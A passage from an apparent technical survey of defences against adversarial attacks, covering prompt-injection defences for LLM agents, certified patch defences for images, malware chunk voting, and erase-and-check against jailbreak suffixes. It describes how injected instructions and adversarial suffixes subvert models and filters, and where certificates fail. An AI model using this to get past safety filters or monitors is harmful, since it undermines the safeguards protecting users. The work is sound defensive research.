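| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
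| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |

Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of outputs that don't follow the injected question and fidelity as the share that don't ignore it. The most secure configurations, two models with SecAlign, reached 99.3% security but only 71.0% and 73.9% fidelity. None of the 48 configurations they tested did well on both measures.

However, fidelity makes SecAlign look more harmful than it was. A model that answers only the inserted question doesn't lose fidelity, because it hasn't ignored the question. SecAlign made the model ignore the question more often, but also process it correctly more often, because it turned many of the cases where the model had followed the question into correct outputs. DefensiveTokens turned most of those cases into omissions. Some of the questions also came with phrases typical of attacks, which a user might be happy to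 lose, so the test doesn't measure how much ordinary text each defence would drop.

Some of the loss also seems avoidable. Hermon and colleagues trained a SecAlign model further to process inserted text rather than ignore it, and to ignore it rather than follow it. On document editing, which this training left out, the share of questions the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it still followed fewer than 1% of them. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence.

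#### When to remove a suspicious passage

How much loss is acceptable depends on the application. Suppose a passage is an attack with probability α, a successful attack costs C_sec, and losing a legitimate passage costs C_fid. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of αC_sec and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − α)C_fid. Removing it is therefore better when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec).

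If an agent can transfer money and a successful attack would do 99 times as much harm as losing a legitimate passage, it should remove any passage with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. For a translator, losing a legitimate passage might do nine times as much harm as a successful attack, which would raise the threshold for removal to 90%.

#### Checking actions instead of text

A defence can also be applied just before the agent takes a consequential action. Zhao and colleagues combined a filter with rules that allow an action, block it or refer it to a person. In a repeat of their tests using only GPT-5.3-Codex, no attack succeeded, and the rules interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls on ordinary tasks. But they wrote some of the rules for the resources their attacks targeted, so the result doesn't show how well the defence handles other attacks.

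Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, check which part of the input led the agent to propose an action. For an action Y and a part X of the input C, they calculate

Δ(X) = log P(Y given C) − log P(Y given C without X).

Suppose the agent proposes a payment with probability 0.8. That probability would be 0.7 without the user's request and 0.01 without a particular email. Using natural logarithms, Δ is 0.13 for the request and 4.38 for the email. Because the email has far more influence than the request, the defence rewrites the email to remove any instructions, deletes the reasoning the agent produced after reading it, and lets the agent choose again. Kim and colleagues report that this stopped almost all attacks on two benchmarks while keeping the agent nearly as useful and fast as it was without a defence.

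The check relies on boundaries that the software already has, so the model doesn't have to infer where the email begins and ends. But an email can also strongly influence the agent for legitimate reasons. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the amount and the account number have to come from the invoice. Kim and colleagues' method is meant to preserve such facts when it rewrites a passage, which limits the damage from a false alarm, but it would probably preserve a forged account number too.

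## Defences that rely on limits to the attacker's control

Kim and colleagues measured how much an agent's action depended on an email by comparing its choices with and without that email. A defender who does not know which part of an input the attacker has changed can make the same kind of comparison by hiding or deleting each part in turn and comparing the model's answers. If the attacker can change only a small part, at least some of these partial inputs contain nothing from the attacker.

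These defences often come with a certificate, a proof that no attack within stated limits changes the output on a given input. Their main measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the defence gets right and for which the proof holds. If certified accuracy is 60%, no attacker who stays within the limits can push accuracy on the test inputs below 60%, even with full knowledge of the defence.

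### Voting over strips of an image

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that classifies an image from narrow vertical bands. The classifier receives one band at a time, with the rest of the image blanked out, and votes for a class. The defence outputs the class with the most votes. CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 pixels wide. One band starts at each column, wrapping around if it reaches the edge, so each photograph gets 32 votes.

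Suppose each band is s columns wide and the attacker adds a patch m columns wide. The patch overlaps a band that starts at any of the patch's m columns or at any of the s − 1 columns before it, so it meets at most

m + s − 1

bands. With s = 4 and m = 5, that is eight bands, and the attacker can't influence the other 24 votes. Each changed vote can cut the leading class's lead by two, because the leader loses a vote and the runner-up gains one. A lead of more than 16 is therefore safe.

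| Votes before the attack | Lead | Worst case after eight votes change | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 7 | 18 | 17 to 15 | Yes |
| 24 to 8 | 16 | 16 to 16 | Only if the rule for ties favours the original winner |
| 22 to 10 | 12 | 14 to 18 | No |

An image with a vote of 22 to 10 isn't necessarily vulnerable, because the attacker would still need a single patch that turns at least six of the eight votes to the same wrong class. Such a patch may not exist.

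The proof uses only the patch's width, so it also covers a strip five columns wide that runs the full height of the image. It also applies to an image that may already contain a patch. If the lead is above 16, the classifier would have given the same answer without the patch, although that answer could still be wrong.

Bands work better than scattered pixels because the attacker's pixels are next to each other. In an example from Levine and Feizi, a patch covers 3 × 3 pixels of an 8 × 8 image. A view of four independently chosen pixels has a 46% chance of including part of the patch, while a 2 × 2 block has a 25% chance. There are also few enough bands to classify all of them. The band method needs 32 classifications per image on CIFAR-10 and gives an exact guarantee, whereas an earlier method that keeps random pixels needs 10,000 to 100,000 and gives only a probabilistic one.

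The method achieved a certified accuracy of 57.6% against a patch of 5 × 5 pixels on CIFAR-10, and an accuracy of 83.8% without an attack. The best earlier certified defence reached 30.3% and 47.8%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the method achieved only 13.9% and 44.6% for a patch of 42 × 42 pixels, probably because a narrow strip often shows too little of the image to tell so many classes apart.

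### Masking in two rounds

Masking a small area and classifying the rest preserves much more of the image. But most of the masked images will still contain the patch, so the attacker may control the majority of the predictions. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) solves this with a second round of masks.

They first choose a set of masks, usually 36 in a 6 × 6 grid, so that at least one mask completely covers the patch wherever it is. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. The defence then works as follows:

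1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the 36 masked images. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every second mask to it. If all the answers with two masks agree with that mask's original answer, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

Suppose a classifier labels a patched photograph of a dog "cat" under 30 masks, "fox" under five and "dog" under the one mask that covers the patch. The defence tests "fox" by adding second masks. One of them covers the patch and changes the answer to "dog", so the defence rejects "fox". When it tests "dog", the first mask already covers the patch, and the answer stays "dog" under every second mask. The defence returns "dog", although the attacker controlled 35 of the 36 single-mask answers.

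The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If it does, the attack fails at every step. The first-round answers can't all be wrong, because one mask removes the patch. A wrong minority answer can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks removes the patch and restores the right answer. If the majority is wrong, the right answer is in the minority and passes the second round.

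Xiang and colleagues compared PatchCleanser with band voting. The table gives accuracy without an attack, followed by certified accuracy.

| Data | Patch, as share of the image | Band voting | PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 83.9%, 56.2% | 98.7%, 89.1% |
| ImageNet | 1% | 44.4%, 17.7% | 84.1%, 66.4% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 44.4%, 14.0% | 83.9%, 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 44.4%, 11.2% | 83.8%, 59.0% |

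PatchCleanser lowers ordinary accuracy on ImageNet by less than one percentage point from the 84.8% that the same classifier reaches without a defence. Part of its advantage over band voting comes from that classifier, a large pretrained model that can use almost the whole image. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser took about 0.67 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 4.7 seconds for band voting. A version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy against a 2% patch fell to 44.3%. When there are fewer masks, each must be larger to cover every position, so it hides more of the object.

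#### When the mask hides what matters

Covering two small areas of a speed limit sign may make its digits unrecognisable, though a dog is usually still recognisable when covered this way. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German road signs, assuming a patch that covers 2.4% of the image. With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the images. In the smaller of the two networks tested, a mask at the border raised the error rate to about 3%, while one over the centre raised it to between 50% and 59%. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit signs with that network.

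The classifiers were then trained on images covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra masks over the centre. Certified accuracy rose to between 53.5% and 60.0%, and accuracy without an attack fell by 0.6 to 2.4 points. The defence and its proof stayed the same.

Actual patches did less damage than the certificates allow for. The better classifier was right on 85.7% of patched images with the defence and 80.7% without it. But Saxena and colleagues placed each patch at random and designed it against the undefended classifier. An attacker who took the defence into account could lower accuracy further, and the certificate guarantees only 60.0%. With the normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser slightly lowered accuracy on patched images because its masks caused mistakes.

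#### More recent masking defences

*PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends masking to images with several labels, still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for images with one label. *CertMask* (2025) reports higher accuracy than PatchCleanser, both with and without certification, and less computation. To certify an image, PatchCleanser has to check each mask alone and every pair of masks, which makes 666 checks for 36 masks. The number of checks in *CertMask* grows linearly with the number of masks.

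Other defences guarantee only that a patch will be detected, which is easier to achieve. With the same masks and a 2% patch on ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified detection for up to 74.3% of images, while PatchCleanser certified the correct label for 62.1%. However, an attacker can then trigger an alarm at will. This may be acceptable if a person can take over, but detection alone is less useful in a driverless car. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified detection to images that the model misclassifies or labels differently under different masks, which earlier methods could not certify.

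### Voting over chunks of a program

Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, apply voting to program files. They cut a file into chunks of z bytes, classify each chunk separately and go with the majority, treating a tie as malicious. An attacker who overwrites p consecutive bytes can affect at most

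Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

chunks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The extra chunk is there because the overwritten bytes may start in the middle of one. With 512-byte chunks, 1,000 overwritten bytes can reach three chunks, and the malicious votes must lead by at least six.

Inserting a single byte near the start of the file shifts every later byte by one, which changes all the later chunks. Gibert and colleagues prevent this by padding each section of the program to a whole number of chunks before classifying the program. Inserted content then fills its own chunks and leaves the others unchanged. The attacker can add votes for "harmless" but can't remove votes for "malicious", so a three-vote lead for "malicious" is enough to withstand three inserted chunks.

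The chunks don't overlap, so the classifier processes each byte only once. The *RS-Del* defence has to classify many copies of the file, each with random bytes deleted, and then take a vote. According to Gibert and colleagues, RS-Del certifies 91% of files against edits of up to 128 bytes, but current attacks usually change thousands.

Chunk voting can cover larger changes than that, but it still needs a limit on their size. If a malicious file has 100 chunks and all of them vote "malicious", an attacker can append 101 chunks that look harmless and win the vote. With 512-byte chunks, that takes only about 52 kilobytes. As Gimenez and colleagues note, making malware bigger barely reduces its usefulness to the attacker, so the application doesn't impose a limit. A monotonic detector, by contrast, keeps its guarantee however much the attacker adds.

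*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 detectors for Windows malware, including certified ones, under attacks that inject up to several megabytes. Detectors that use expert-designed features did best on almost every measure, including resistance to attacks. The comparison isn't completely even, because Ponte and colleagues set the uncertified detectors to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless files but left the certified ones at a simple majority, fearing that a change would interfere with their certificates. Such interference seems avoidable for chunk voting, because if the detector required 60% of votes instead of a majority, the defender could check whether the share stays above 60% after the worst possible change.

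### Deleting text from a prompt

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, protect chatbots from users who add a string of tokens to a harmful request so that the model complies. The added string might also make a safety filter miss a request it would otherwise catch. In their tests, adding 12 tokens reduced one filter's detection rate from 100% to zero.

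The erase-and-check defence runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker has added at most d tokens to the end, one of these versions is exactly the original request, so the defence rejects the altered prompt whenever the filter flags the original.

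This defence needs no second round, because one alarm is enough to reject the prompt and the attacker gains nothing by causing more. The certified accuracy is the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. It was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test prompts with DistilBERT, a smaller model trained for the task. With d = 20, the defence also correctly accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

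#### Why the position of the added text matters

If the attacker can add text anywhere in the prompt, the defence has to try deleting tokens at every position. The table shows how many versions of a 100-token prompt the defence must check when the attacker may have added up to 20 of those tokens.

| Where the added tokens may be | What the defence deletes | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | The last 1 to 20 tokens | 21 |
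| In one block anywhere | Every block of 1 to 20 tokens | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | Every set of 1 to 20 tokens | More than 5 × 10²⁰ |

For a prompt of n tokens and an attack of up to d tokens, the number of checks grows roughly as d if the adversarial text is at the end, as n × d if it is one block anywhere in the prompt, and as nᵈ if its tokens are scattered. Kumar and colleagues measured the running time per prompt with DistilBERT on a single graphics processor. Protecting against one block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds, while protecting against scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

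More checks also create more chances of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would reject 2% of safe prompts and 1,811 checks would reject 84%. In practice the versions are similar, so the mistakes tend to coincide. Llama 2 still accepted fewer safe prompts when the defence had to check every block, but DistilBERT, which Kumar and colleagues had trained on shortened safe prompts, continued to accept 98.3% of them.

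A defender can save time by checking only some of the versions. When it checked a random 30% of them, the defence caught more than 90% of the altered prompts in under 0.03 seconds each. However, the guarantee no longer holds when some versions go unchecked, and the attacks in that test targeted only the filter.

Erase-and-check doesn't provide the same guarantee against indirect prompt injection, where the original text is harmless and the attacker adds the harmful part. Deleting the right passage would restore the original text, but the defence couldn't identify it among the many shortened versions.

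### When the assumed limit is wrong

A certificate can fail if the patch is just one pixel wider than the masks are designed to cover. Saxena and colleagues' smaller network uses images 32 pixels wide, with masks that are nine pixels wide and start five pixels apart. These masks can cover any patch up to five pixels wide. If a six-pixel-wide patch covers columns 4 to 9, counting from 0, the first mask covers columns 0 to 8 and the second covers columns 5 to 13, so each leaves one column of the patch visible. The proof then fails at its first step, which requires at least one masked image that is certain to be free of the patch.

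The attack may still fail, since one column of a patch may not be enough to fool the classifier, but the certificate no longer covers it. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that underestimating the patch's size or shape undermines the defence. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that PatchGuard, an earlier masking defence, loses all robustness if the patch is even slightly larger than expected.

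Band voting loses its protection more gradually. Each extra column of patch width adds one band that the attacker can influence and raises the necessary lead by two votes. A vote of 25 to 7 is safe against a patch five columns wide but not one seven columns wide. A unanimous vote is safe against patches up to 12 columns wide. The defender doesn't have to fix the patch size in advance, because the lead determines how wide a patch each image can withstand. Levine and Feizi found that the best band width didn't seem to depend on patch size, so one trained model could cover many sizes.

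Adding a second patch can do more harm than enlarging the first. Two 5 × 5 pixel patches in different parts of a CIFAR-10 image can overlap 16 of the 32 bands, which could turn a vote that was unanimous before the attack into a tie. With PatchCleanser, no single mask covers both patches, so all 36 first-round predictions could agree on the wrong label.

Certificates can also fail when the attacker uses an operation that the proof doesn't cover. If a user adds text to a harmful request and also misspells a word in it, deleting text can't restore the original. Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work. In malware detection, *RS-Del* (2023) compares its certificate, which can cover deleted, inserted and replaced bytes, with an older one that covers only replacements. The older certificate is based on the number of positions at which two files differ, so an attacker who inserts one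 byte at the beginning may change nearly every position and exceed any reasonable limit.

These limits are partly guesses about what attackers can do, and some of the attacks in earlier sections exceed them. The patch that Lu and colleagues used against robots covered about 13% of the external camera's image, while most tests of certified defences assume 1% to 3%. Such limits can also become outdated quickly, as shown by the growth in the number of points that a laser can add to a LiDAR scan.

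### Protection against one kind of change does not carry over to another

Suppose a detector has 100 features, each of which votes "malicious" if its value is above 0.5, and the majority decides. In one malicious file, every feature is 0.53. An attacker who can set ten features to any value can change only ten votes, so the detector still flags the file by 90 votes to 10, but an attacker who can lower every feature by 0.05 can change all 100 votes and evade detection.

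A linear classifier can have the opposite weakness. In the linear example with 100 equal weights, small changes to every feature shifted the score by 0.5, while free control of ten features shifted it by up to 1.0. If a file scores 0.7 above the threshold, only the attacker who controls ten features can bring it below.

Levine and Feizi tested how their band method, which protects against patches, handles small changes to every pixel. The certificate doesn't apply to such changes because they reach all 32 bands. Under this attack, the defended model was less accurate than an ordinary undefended model, though not dramatically.

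Adversarial training, in which the defender adds attacked examples to the training data, has a similar limitation. Gibert and colleagues describe a malware detector that Lucas and colleagues trained on weak versions of three attacks. This kind of training takes a lot of computing power and requires the defender to know which changes attackers will make. It also doesn't guarantee protection against attacks that differ much from the training examples. In Pang and colleagues' results for joint credit and image models, for example, training on ordinary adversarial examples did little to stop dominating inputs.

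#### Defending against several kinds of change at once

A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can try to defend against several. An input is then safe only if all of them fail on it. If 60% of inputs are safe from one attack and 60% from another, as few as 20% might be safe from both.

PatchCleanser can cover more attacks by adding masks. Xiang and colleagues measured the effect on 500 ImageNet images, choosing masks to fit each assumption about the attack.

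| What the attacker may add | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square patch covering 1% of the image | 68.2% |
| One rectangular patch of any shape covering up to 1% | 49.8% |
| One square patch covering 2% | 63.2% |
| Two square patches covering 1% each | 45.8% |

Letting the attacker use any rectangular patch, without making it larger, reduced certified accuracy by 18 points. Splitting a patch covering 2% of the image into two halves reduced certified accuracy by 17 points. Certifying an image against two patches also takes more computation, because it requires checking combinations of up to four masks. With 36 masks, there are 66,711 combinations, about 100 times as many as for one patch.

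Overestimating the size of a single patch weakens the defence less than allowing for uncertainty about the number of patches. When Xiang and colleagues chose masks for patches larger than the real one, accuracy without an attack hardly changed and certified accuracy fell gradually. The defence still certified 46.1% of images with masks large enough for a patch covering 8% of the image, and 20.5% with masks for a patch covering a quarter of the image. A defender who is unsure about the patch size can therefore leave a generous margin.

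Each new combination of limits may also need its own proof. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) addresses this problem for attackers who alter training data and may also alter the test input. It sets separate limits on how many training examples the attacker can change, how far each example's features can move, how far its label can move, and how far the test input can move. Its method computes a bound for each component separately and combines the bounds automatically, whereas in earlier work changing any of these limits could require a new derivation by hand.

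Rose and Oprea also replace the usual single number, such as the largest safe patch, with the set of all combinations of number and size of changes that a prediction can withstand. A model might tolerate large changes to a few training examples or small changes to many, but not large changes to many. The same description would suit evasion, where a prediction might withstand one wide patch on an image or two narrow ones.
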